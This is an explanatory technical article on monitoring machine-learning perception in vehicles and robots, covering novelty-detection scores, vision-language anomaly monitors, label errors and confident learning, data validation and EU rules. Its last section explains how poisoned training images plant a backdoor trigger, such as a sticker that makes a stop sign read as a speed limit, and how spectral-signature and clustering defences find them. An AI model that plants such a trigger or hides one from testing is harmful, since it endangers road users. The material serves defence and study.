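| Corrupted | A lorry blurred by raindrops on the lens, when the training set held thousands of such images | A lorry behind bands of false colour from a failing image chip, which no training image showed |

A sharpness check may flag an image blurred by raindrops, but it will pass a clear image of an overturned lorry. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an unusual scene like the lorry from a new kind of object, such as a dog crossing the road in front of a model that has no label for dogs. The model could still label the lorry correctly, but any label it gives the dog will be wrong.

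An input can also be unfamiliar to the model even though the designers meant the machine to handle it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. A rare European sign is within that domain, but the model may have had too few examples to learn it. The rare sign calls for more training data, whereas the Chinese sign means that the car is somewhere its safety case does not cover.

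The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also vague. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a classifier's test images in steps. Its accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, then 55, then 38, and there was no obvious step at which the images became unfamiliar.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

A classifier usually reports a probability with its answer, and a low probability might seem a natural warning. The network first computes a raw score zᵢ for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

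pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so "none of these" is not a possible answer. Suppose the classes are car, lorry and pedestrian, and an image of a dog produces raw scores of 1, 0 and 4. The softmax gives "pedestrian" a probability of 94 per cent. Scores of 11, 10 and 14 would give the same 94 per cent, because the result depends only on the differences between scores. The probability therefore doesn't show whether the image matched any class well.

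Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that these probabilities are often high for wrong predictions on unfamiliar data. Matthias Hein and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect this in 2019, when they proved that, for a common type of network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes the confidence in some class towards 100 per cent. A camera can't produce inputs that extreme because its pixels have a maximum brightness, but the theorem shows that confidence need not fall as inputs become less like the training data.

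### Five scores for unfamiliarity

Researchers have proposed many scores to replace or reinterpret the reported confidence. The table lists five common ones, written so that a higher value means a less familiar input. Here h is the input's features, a list of numbers from one of the network's last layers.

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max pᵢ | No class stands out from the rest |
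| Energy | −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) | The raw scores are low overall |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | (h − μ)ᵀV⁻¹(h − μ) | The features are far from the average μ of the nearest class, given the usual spread V |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖h − hₖ‖ | The features are far from those of the k-th closest training example |
| Reconstruction error | ‖x − x̂‖² | An autoencoder's copy x̂ differs from the input x |

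The Mahalanobis distance has the same form as the statistic g that a Kalman filter uses to test its residuals, with the class average in place of the prediction. Reconstruction error needs no class labels. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), for example, trained autoencoders for a baseline monitor on 125,969 images from replays of 630 normal driving scenes.

The scores can disagree about the same input. Here are two images with invented raw scores for lorry, car and bus:

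| Image | Raw scores | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large van | 9, 8, 2 | 73% | −9.3 |
| An overturned lorry | 3, −2, −2 | 99% | −3.0 |

An alarm for probabilities below 90 per cent would flag the van but not the overturned lorry, while an alarm for energies above −6 would flag only the lorry. The van strongly resembles two classes, whereas the overturned lorry weakly resembles one. Energy is the better measure of unfamiliarity here, although the classifier is more likely to misclassify the van.

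The two distance scores can also give conflicting results. Suppose one feature has the values −5, −4 and −3 in night-time images of buses and 3, 4 and 5 in daytime ones. A new image with the value 0 lies at the class average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, but it is 3 units from the closest training example. The nearest-neighbour score handles such clusters better, but the machine has to store features from the training set and search them for every new input.

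Every score except reconstruction error depends on what the classifier computes. If the classifier's features omit the detail that makes a scene strange, none of these four scores will reveal that the scene is strange. An autoencoder may copy a simple image well even if it was not trained on any like it, so a blank wall across the road might get a low reconstruction error.

### How well the scores work

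Researchers usually summarise a detector with two numbers. One is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, suppose four familiar images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four unfamiliar ones score 4, 5, 7 and 8. The unfamiliar image scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

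The false positive rate at 95 per cent detection is closer to what a designer needs to know. The tester lowers the threshold until the detector catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs, then counts the share of familiar inputs that it also flags. (Some papers swap the roles and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that slip through when the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones.)

A detector can have a good AUROC and still have a high false positive rate. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 has to flag 43 per cent of familiar inputs to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones. With an AUROC of 0.99 it still has to flag 5 per cent, which could mean a false alarm every two seconds on a camera that takes ten images a second.

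Results also depend on how different the unfamiliar inputs are. OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark that Jingyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, separates near shifts, such as photographs of objects that resemble the known classes, from far shifts, such as close-ups of textures. These are approximate AUROCs for a standard image classifier with 1,000 classes:

| Score | Near shifts | Far shifts |
|---|---|---|
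| Maximum softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.74 |

By 2024, the best methods that left the classifier unchanged reached about 0.96 on far shifts but only about 0.81 on near ones. Near shifts are probably the more important test for a car, which is much more likely to encounter an unusual lorry than a close-up of tree bark.

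Tests on driving images can make detection look easier than it is. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to tell damaged roads from clean ones, and it reached an AUROC of almost 1. But the images of clean roads came from one dataset and those of damaged roads from another, with different cameras and locations. Runwal and colleagues conclude that the detector had mostly learned to tell the datasets apart. It also raised false alarms on lane markings.

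### Does detecting the unfamiliar make a machine safe?

The case for these detectors rests on four premises:

1. The model is reliable on inputs that resemble its training data.
2. It is unreliable on inputs that do not.
3. A detector can tell the two apart in time.
4. The machine has something safe to do when the detector raises an alarm.

If all four hold, the machine acts only on reliable answers. The benchmark results already cast doubt on whether the detector can separate inputs when the shift is near. Guérin and colleagues dispute the first two premises, arguing that whether an input is familiar is a different question from whether the model handles it correctly. A model may label a slightly over-bright image correctly and get an ordinary one wrong. They therefore say a monitor should aim to predict the model's errors, whatever input causes them.

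To test this, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, using their knowledge of which images were unfamiliar. They paired familiar test images with 27 sets of unfamiliar ones (new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks) and ran two networks on them. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the networks' errors in most cases, because the networks also made errors on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered or attacked, and it also rejected many correct answers.

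The 7 per cent probably understates the problem on the road, because it depends on the mix of test images. Suppose a classifier is right on 93.7 per cent of familiar images and always wrong on new classes. A perfect detector of new classes would catch 94 per cent of its errors if half the images showed new classes, but only about 14 per cent if one image in 100 did, because most errors would then come from familiar images.

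Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the best at spotting unfamiliar images were not always the best at catching the model's errors. Developers normally fit a monitor to all the training data, including images that the model gets wrong, so the monitor learns to accept them. Leaving those images out raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no loss of precision.

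Judging a monitor by how well it predicts errors has a drawback. The test needs inputs with known correct answers, and nobody can label examples of a situation that nobody has seen or thought of. A monitor that does well on the errors in a test set may have learned to recognise only those errors. A novelty score needs only the training data, so it can at least respond to an unforeseen situation.

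The two sides disagree more about how to judge a monitor than about how to build one. Guérin and colleagues also fit their monitors without examples of unsafe inputs, and they point out that most existing novelty detectors can serve as error detectors without modification. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise studies how to set thresholds for unknown threats, but judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to camera-based aircraft landing, acknowledges that novelty is at best a rough guide to error.

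Developers should therefore judge monitors by the errors they catch, because those errors cause harm. But a good test result applies only to the kinds of input tested. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a monitor against every threat that a safety analysis identifies, because the same monitor may work well against one and badly against another. For threats outside the analysis, an input's novelty is still useful evidence, though a weak guarantee.

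### Which errors matter to the task

Many model errors are harmless, so a monitor doesn't need to predict all of them. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a delivery drone whose detector misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed will probably fly on safely, but missing a nearby tree could cause a crash. They argue that a monitor should estimate how an error will affect the whole machine, using the machine's current situation and other sensors as well as the model's input.

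Unfamiliar conditions can also cause many errors in a row. If a detector missed an object in 10 per cent of images at random, it would miss it six times in a row only once in a million attempts. But a drone that flies at night with a model trained on daytime images has the same problem in every image, so a long run of misses is much more likely. Sinha and colleagues note that developers usually train on shuffled images from many trips, while a vehicle on one trip may meet only one kind of weather.

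A machine can also reduce how often it meets unfamiliar inputs. For example, a drone that learned a model of its own motion from gentle flights can avoid aggressive manoeuvres, which its data doesn't cover. This system-level view is a research agenda rather than an experimental result, and Sinha and colleagues describe monitoring a full robot this way as largely unsolved.

Some recent work measures monitors by their effect on a task. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) checks the internal signals of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Besides AUROC, it reports how far into a failed attempt the monitor first detected the failure. In simulation the check took 0.026 milliseconds, so it would add almost no delay.

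### Asking a model whether the scene makes sense

Some dangerous scenes contain only familiar objects, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights or a stop sign printed on a billboard. A driving model may recognise each object correctly and still brake for the billboard. Researchers have therefore tried vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, because their broad training may let them detect whether the objects belong together.

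In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 vision-language models on real driving images. Asked simply whether the scene was anomalous, GPT-5 was right 83 per cent of the time and caught 77 per cent of the anomalies, but it took an average of 28.7 seconds per image. A car at 30 m/s would travel about 860 metres in that time. Newer models may be more accurate, but they would also have to be far faster.

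The model did better when asked to describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather first, then use those descriptions and the image to decide whether the scene was anomalous. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share of anomalies caught rose from 62 to 90 per cent. An optimised version was 88 per cent accurate but needed five queries and 17.8 seconds per image.

Brusnicki and colleagues used the method to label images for training a much smaller model, and people reviewed and corrected about half of the labels. Before this training, the small model did little better than guessing. Afterwards it was 94 per cent accurate, detected 91 per cent of the anomalies and took 0.08 seconds per image.

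The model is fast and accurate, but the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so it may do worse on other roads and cameras. About half the test images contained anomalies, which are far rarer in ordinary driving. The results imply that the model flagged about 3 per cent of normal images, which would mean about two false alarms a minute at one image per second. Unusual lighting and fog were the hardest anomalies to detect, although a sharpness or contrast check might catch some of them.

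Runwal and colleagues propose running a vision-language model alongside a car's main software. The model could hand control to a backup system if it detected an anomaly. They have not yet tried this on a vehicle. In a test on short windows of recorded video, the model took about half a second per window and caught 51 of 66 hazards. It also raised 84 false alarms on 180 normal windows, so a car that reacted to every alarm would be unusable.

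After one method compressed the model's weights to four bits each, the model caught only 7 of the 66 hazards. Its overall accuracy still rose from 60 to 69 per cent, because it now answered "normal" most of the time and most windows were normal. A developer who checked only accuracy and speed would have chosen this version. Runwal and colleagues say that the system must not be the only layer of safety. The clips came from practice material for the British driving theory test, so performance in everyday traffic could differ.

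Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, come closer to the system-level view by judging what the car does. Driving past a stop sign on a billboard is correct, while stopping for it is a mistake. The monitor works in two steps:

1. The model examines 2.5 seconds of video from before the car's decisive action and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait.
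2. It then compares that prediction with how the car actually moved, using a fixed rule.

On 235 computer-generated clips, this method was 83 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for asking a single question about the video. It caught 77 per cent of wrong actions, compared with 54 per cent for the single question, but it also raised more false alarms on correct actions (12 per cent, compared with 7).

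Most of the monitor's failures were in the more dangerous cases. In a variant that used hand-marked decision times, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Half the variant's errors came from scenes with a road mural. The median delay was 46.9 seconds, so this version could help review recorded journeys but not prevent a crash. Adejumo and colleagues also chose part of the model's instructions by trying more than 30 wordings on the same clips, so the result needs confirmation on new scenes and real footage.

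*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time a robot spends diagnosing a problem may cause the collision the diagnosis was meant to prevent. One way to avoid this is to do the slow reasoning in advance. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) ask a large model during normal operation to list what could go wrong nearby, such as high temperatures or a person at risk. These queries took 4 to 16 seconds on their drone. A smaller model converts the listed dangers and descriptions of scenes known to be safe into lists of numbers, so that similar meanings have similar numbers.

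After another monitor raises an alarm, the robot can check a place by comparing a description of the place with those dangers. It treats the place as unsafe if the description is closer to a danger than nearly all the safe descriptions are. With this check, a walking robot could distinguish a harmless ladder from a person standing on one. The check took 0.011 seconds, and planning a path took another 1.3 seconds.

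The best version of the fast check had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of unsafe and safe descriptions it classified correctly) of 90 per cent on data from that robot in a room under construction. A slower reasoning model queried on the spot reached 87 per cent. With two other models for converting the text, the fast check reached only 73 and 66 per cent, so its accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model. It also relies on an object detector to describe the surroundings, so the description will omit any object the detector misses.

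## Errors in training data

Most of the monitors for unfamiliar inputs described so far compare an input with the training data, so they cannot help when the training data are wrong. If annotators, the people who label the examples, failed to label distant cyclists in thousands of images, the monitor will not flag a distant cyclist as unfamiliar, and the model will still fail to detect it.

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van, training treats that part of the image as background and penalises the model for detecting a person there. One such mistake among thousands of correct labels does little harm, but if annotators regularly overlook half-hidden pedestrians, the model learns to ignore them. The fault stays in every vehicle that runs the model until developers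 retrain and replace it.

Errors in the test data can hide errors in the training data, because the same annotators usually label both by the same rules. Suppose the test images show 1,000 pedestrians, and the annotators labelled 900 but left out 100 who were half hidden. A model that finds only 880 of the labelled pedestrians scores about 98 per cent, although it finds 88 per cent of all the pedestrians. If a better model also finds 60 of the unlabelled pedestrians, the test counts those 60 as false alarms.

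Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled KITTI, a widely used set of street images, and found large differences when they scored several detectors against the original and new labels. YOLOv8, which had trained on the original labels, scored 74.7 out of 100 against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, reversing the ranking of the two detectors. Part of YOLOv8's drop comes from regions that KITTI's annotators had deliberately left unlabelled. On another street dataset, Cityscapes, every detector scored higher with the new labels.

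### Six kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example | Likely effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | "Cyclist" for a pedestrian pushing a bicycle | It confuses the two classes |
| Missing object | No box around a half-hidden car | It ignores such cars |
| Misplaced box | A box 1 metre ahead of the car | It reports positions with a similar error |
| Duplicates | 600 nearly identical images of one junction | One scene has far too much influence |
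| Gap in coverage | No images of snow | Its behaviour in snow is unpredictable |
| Copied mistake | Labels from an older model that missed dark cars | It misses dark cars too |

The 2025 paper *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* attributes misplaced bounding boxes to unclear rules for hidden objects, tired annotators and unstable labelling tools. It adds that the same errors recur when a project has no process for reviewing and correcting them.

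Duplicates can also inflate a test score. A car camera that records ten images a second takes 600 nearly identical images during a one-minute wait at a red light. If a developer randomly puts a fifth of all images in the test set, about 120 of the 600 end up there, and the model has already trained on near-copies of them. Keeping all images from a journey in either the training set or the test set avoids the problem.

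Labels generated by a model can look accurate on inspection even when many objects are unlabeled. *CROWD* (2026) describes a collection of dashcam recordings in which a detector labeled the objects. One of the developers reviewed 480 frames and judged all 1,296 boxes correct, but the detector had missed another 423 objects, about a quarter of all those in the frames. A model trained on these labels could learn to miss similar objects. The paper also warns that a reviewer who sees the detector's boxes may accept them too readily.

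### Confident learning on eight images

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to find wrong labels by comparing a dataset's labels with a model's predictions. The model must not have been trained on the records being checked, because it could have memorised their wrong labels. In their experiments, the researchers usually split the data into four parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the other three.

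Here are eight images with invented predictions:

| Image | Given label | Probability of pedestrian | Probability of cyclist | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.05 | Pedestrian |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.10 | Pedestrian |
| 3 | Pedestrian | 0.85 | 0.15 | Pedestrian |
| 4 | Pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.90 | Cyclist |
| 5 | Cyclist | 0.15 | 0.85 | Cyclist |
| 6 | Cyclist | 0.25 | 0.75 | Cyclist |
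| 7 | Cyclist | 0.60 | 0.40 | None |
| 8 | Cyclist | 0.80 | 0.20 | Pedestrian |

The method first sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the images with that label. For pedestrians this is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.70, and for cyclists it is (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.55. An image's likely label is the class whose probability for that image reaches the class's threshold. If more than one class reaches its threshold, the method takes the most probable one.

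The software then counts the images for each combination of given and likely label:

| | Likely pedestrian | Likely cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Given "pedestrian" | 3 | 1 |
| Given "cyclist" | 1 | 2 |

The method flags images 4 and 8, where the two labels differ. Image 7 reaches neither threshold, so the method does not count it. A simpler rule that flagged every image whose given label differs from the most probable class would also have flagged image 7. Separate thresholds help because a model may be more confident about one class than another.

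To estimate the overall error rate, the software scales each row so that it adds up to the number of images with that label. The cyclist row becomes 1.33 and 2.67, so the estimate is 2.33 wrong labels out of eight, or 29 per cent. A useful estimate would need far more than eight images.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the object's true class. For instance, annotators are more likely to label a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. The assumption is a reasonable approximation for many datasets, but in street images the chance also depends on the individual object. A small pedestrian in shadow is harder to label than a large one in sunlight.

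Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that confident learning finds every wrong label under certain conditions. One condition is that annotators are more likely to give a label to objects of its own class than to objects of any other class. If annotators call nearly every cargo bike a motorcycle, the model learns the same mistake and its predictions match the wrong labels.

Rare but correct examples can also look like errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) shows an image labeled "airplane" that was taken from inside the cockpit, looking out at the runway. The label was right, but the error-detection method flagged it because most images of aircraft show the outside. If a developer automatically deletes every flagged image, the dataset loses some of its rarest examples, which the model may need most. It is safer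 to have people review the flagged images first.

### How common are wrong labels?

The 2021 study applied confident learning to ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Five people then reviewed each flagged example, or each one in a sample for the two largest datasets. They confirmed about half of the flags, and Northcutt and colleagues estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3 per cent. The rates ranged from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for quick drawings. The figures are minimums because nobody checked the examples the method did not flag.

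In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, compared with the 2021 estimate of 6 per cent, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the team also revised the definitions of some classes. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, although the original format allowed only one label per image.

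Neither people nor models were reliable alone. On a set of difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted or added the model's answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues recommend using both and checking repeatedly, because annotators discover many unclear cases only while labelling.

Label errors are more common in test sets made from images that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36 per cent of the images in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label. This estimate is approximate because one person supplied the reference labels for part of it. When a model disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong, so a set of apparent model failures also includes label errors. Failures that a developer collects from a fleet of vehicles are likely to include label errors for the same reason.

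### Missed objects and misplaced boxes

Confident learning, as described above, checks existing labels, so it misses objects that annotators overlooked. In street images, overlooked objects are often a larger problem than wrong labels. The table gives the errors that Penquitt and colleagues found, as a percentage of the original number of boxes. A "large, clear" object is at least 40 pixels high and has a probability of at least 80 per cent, based on the annotators' answers.

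| Error | KITTI, all objects | KITTI, large, clear objects | Cityscapes, all objects | Cityscapes, large, clear objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Misplaced box | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Whether missing or misplaced boxes are more common in KITTI depends heavily on which objects are counted. Misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones when only large, clear objects are included. But this stricter count leaves out some objects that matter. A car 1.5 metres high falls below the count's 40-pixel minimum at about 27 metres, a distance a driver covers in two seconds at 50 km/h. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a smaller check by another team, which also found many missing boxes and added 430 to the original 566 in 97 KITTI images.

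Learned observation assertions find overlooked objects by checking whether a model's detections behave like a real object. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, built the method into a program called Fixy. To find missed objects in lidar data, it works as follows:

1. A detector processes the recording, and the program links overlapping boxes from successive moments into tracks.
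2. It also matches the detector's boxes with human labels at each moment, and removes every track that has a human label.
3. It compares the size and speed of each remaining object with the usual values for its class, learned from existing labels.
4. It ranks the tracks by plausibility, so that human auditors can check the most convincing ones first.

A track's score is the average logarithm of its plausibility values. In an example from the paper, a lorry appears in two successive scans with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 m/s. If these have plausibility values of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is −1.17. A false detection whose size changes greatly might have values of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.02, and would rank lower with a score of −2.70. The format can also link detections from different sensors, although the tests used only a lidar model and human labels.

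Fixy found missed objects in 32 of 46 scenes from a public dataset released by Lyft, even though a commercial vendor had labelled it. On average, 69 per cent of Fixy's top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 39 per cent for the best version of a hand-written rule. On the researchers' own dataset, the figures were much closer, at 76 and 71 per cent. In one 15-second scene that the researchers audited completely, Fixy found 18 of the 24 missed objects. It also found a motorcycle close to the car, visible for less than a second, that both the annotators and an internal audit had missed. Fixy cannot find objects that the detector also misses.

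Later tests suggest that finding label errors is still difficult. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) found in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* that even the best methods they tried missed up to 66 per cent of the errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels. They also warn that poor relabelling can introduce more errors than it fixes. In their 2026 study, three specialised methods did worse than listing the detector's unmatched boxes in order of confidence. On KITTI, that list found 62 per cent of the errors, and 57 per cent of the boxes on it marked real errors. The specialised methods had done well in earlier tests with artificial errors, which were probably easier to find than real ones.

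Sensor timing can cause misplaced boxes. A rotating lidar typically takes 0.1 seconds to scan its surroundings, but a dataset gives all the boxes in a scan the same timestamp. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) shows a box in the Argoverse 2 dataset that fits points recorded 0.03 seconds from its timestamp. For a car moving at 30 m/s, that would put the box 0.9 metres from the car's true position.

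Justo Miro and colleagues corrected misplaced bounding boxes by looking for a path that a vehicle could physically follow and that fitted the lidar points after allowing for movement. In three datasets (Argoverse 2, a truck dataset and one of their own), they found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres, with fast-moving objects affected most. The errors changed detectors' test scores by more than a new method typically improves on the previous best, so some published improvements may be smaller than the effect of label errors.

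### Automated checks before training

A data validation pipeline is a set of programs that check new data before training. The first check usually compares each record with a schema, a list of the required fields and their permitted values. Here is an invented record that passes:

| Field | Schema rule | Record | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Car, lorry, pedestrian or cyclist | Car | Lorry |
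| Length | 0.2 to 25 m | 4.5 m | 12.0 m |
| Distance | 0 to 200 m | 32.0 m | 32.9 m |
| Time | Within 0.1 s of the image | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |

The schema would catch a misspelt class or a length of −4.5 metres, but it accepts this record because every value is permitted. If the annotator also overlooked a pedestrian, there is no record of that pedestrian to check. Kang and colleagues similarly argue that errors in perception data rarely break the rules that work well for tables of numbers.

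*Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking robot recordings for sensor failures, wrong timestamps and calibration drift before anyone labels attempts as successes or failures. Developers can then discard corrupted records but keep accurate recordings of a robot failing. The labels need a separate check, because an accurate recording may come with an instruction that describes a different action. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) aims to find these mismatches. For *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), staff reviewed videos of robot demonstrations against twelve criteria, including unintended contact and sensor faults.

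The next check compares whole batches of data. If annotators marked an average of 2.1 pedestrians per image last month and 1.3 this month, they may have started missing people, or the cars may have driven on quieter roads. The check detects the change, but someone has to look at the images to explain it.

Developers can compare the training data with data from operation in the same way. A difference that develops after deployment is called drift. This invented example also gives the share of pedestrians that a model misses in each condition:

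| Condition | Share of training images | Share of images in operation | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 80% | 50% | 2% |
| Day, rain | 12% | 15% | 4% |
| Night, dry | 6% | 25% | 8% |
| Night, rain | 2% | 10% | 20% |

One measure of the difference is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two shares, which is (30 + 3 + 19 + 8) / 2 = 30 percentage points. If each image shows the same number of pedestrians, the same model and labels give a miss rate of 3.0 per cent on a test set with the training mix but 5.6 per cent in operation.

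Comparing the shares requires no new object labels, so developers can do it often, but it finds only the differences they thought to measure. If the table left out the weather, the comparison would not detect a shift from dry nights to wet ones. Measuring the miss rates requires correct labels for data from operation, so developers still need people to label a regular sample of new images.

### Standards and the EU AI Act

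ISO/IEC 5259 requires an organisation to manage data quality throughout the data's life. This includes setting requirements for the task, choosing measures and checking the data against them. The standard sets no universal limit on the share of wrong labels, and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Developers must also manage how they collect, label and clean the data, and must examine it for bias and gaps.

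Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies directly to AI safety components in road-traffic management and in medical devices that need an outside assessment, which can include surgical robots. It does not directly bind makers of cars, drones or trains, because separate EU safety laws cover those vehicles. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes AI rules under those laws.

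The 2026 amendments postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

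## Deliberately poisoned training data

Unlike accidental labelling mistakes, poisoned examples are chosen for their effect on the model. If the attacker wants to make the model worse at everything, an ordinary accuracy test will probably reveal the damage. A backdoor is much harder to find because the model learns from the poisoned examples to misbehave only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present.

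Suppose a supplier provides images for a model that reads traffic signs. Some show stop signs with a particular small sticker and are labeled "speed limit". The model may learn that the sticker means a speed limit. It still reads ordinary stop signs correctly because it was trained on thousands of correct examples. On the road, the attacker can then cause a misreading with a sticker, without the equipment used to forge sensor inputs.

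The developer then tests the model on 10,000 ordinary images. If none shows the sticker, the backdoor never activates and the score looks normal. Even if ten did and the model misread them all, its accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) measured this effect on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With 250 poisoned images, the models scored 92 to 93 per cent on the ordinary test, the same as a model trained on clean data. But they misread about 90 per cent of images containing the trigger.

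Confident learning can also miss these wrong labels. If the model that checks the labels was trained on other poisoned images, it has learned the trigger and predicts the false label.

### Searching the training set

Tran and colleagues look for poisoned examples in the features from one of the model's last layers. A trigger determines the label by itself, so training tends to give it a strong effect on the features. Their method works in five steps:

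1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take the features hᵢ of every image with a given label and subtract their average, h̄.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred features vary most, called the top singular vector.
4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new model from scratch.

Here are eight images labelled "speed limit", with two invented features each. The average is (4, 3).

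| Image | Features | Minus the average | Squared distance from the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (−2, −2) | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (−2, −1) | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (−2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | (1, 2) | (−3, −1) | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | (3, 2) | (−1, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| 6 (clean but unusual) | (2, 8) | (−2, 5) | 29 | 4 |
| 7 (poisoned) | (10, 2) | (6, −1) | 37 | 36 |
| 8 (poisoned) | (10, 4) | (6, 1) | 37 | 36 |

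The squared deviations add up to 98 for the first feature and 34 for the second. The two features are uncorrelated, so v is (1, 0) and the score is the square of the first deviation. Image 6 is nearly as far from the average as the poisoned images, so distance alone would barely separate them, but its score is only 4.

The developer has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes one and a half times that many from each class. With a limit of two, it would remove three images here, including image 4, which is clean. On CIFAR-10, the method removed most, and often all, of the poisoned images. After retraining, the trigger had almost no effect.

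The method assumes that the poisoned and clean features have clearly different averages. Tran and colleagues proved that it works if the squared distance between the averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. For this guarantee to hold, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart if 5 per cent of the class is poisoned, and about 24 if 1 per cent is poisoned. The method may still work with a smaller gap.

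Activation clustering rests on a similar assumption. As *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains, a network gives clean and poisoned images the same label for different reasons, and its last hidden layer should reflect the difference. The method reduces that layer's outputs to a few dimensions and splits the images in each class into two groups. Images 7 and 8 in the table would form one of these groups.

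The sorting algorithm always produces two groups, even if the class is clean, so the developer needs another test, such as checking whether one group is unusually small. A clean class can also split for harmless reasons, for example into day and night images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that a subtle trigger, such as a single changed pixel, may not separate the groups well.

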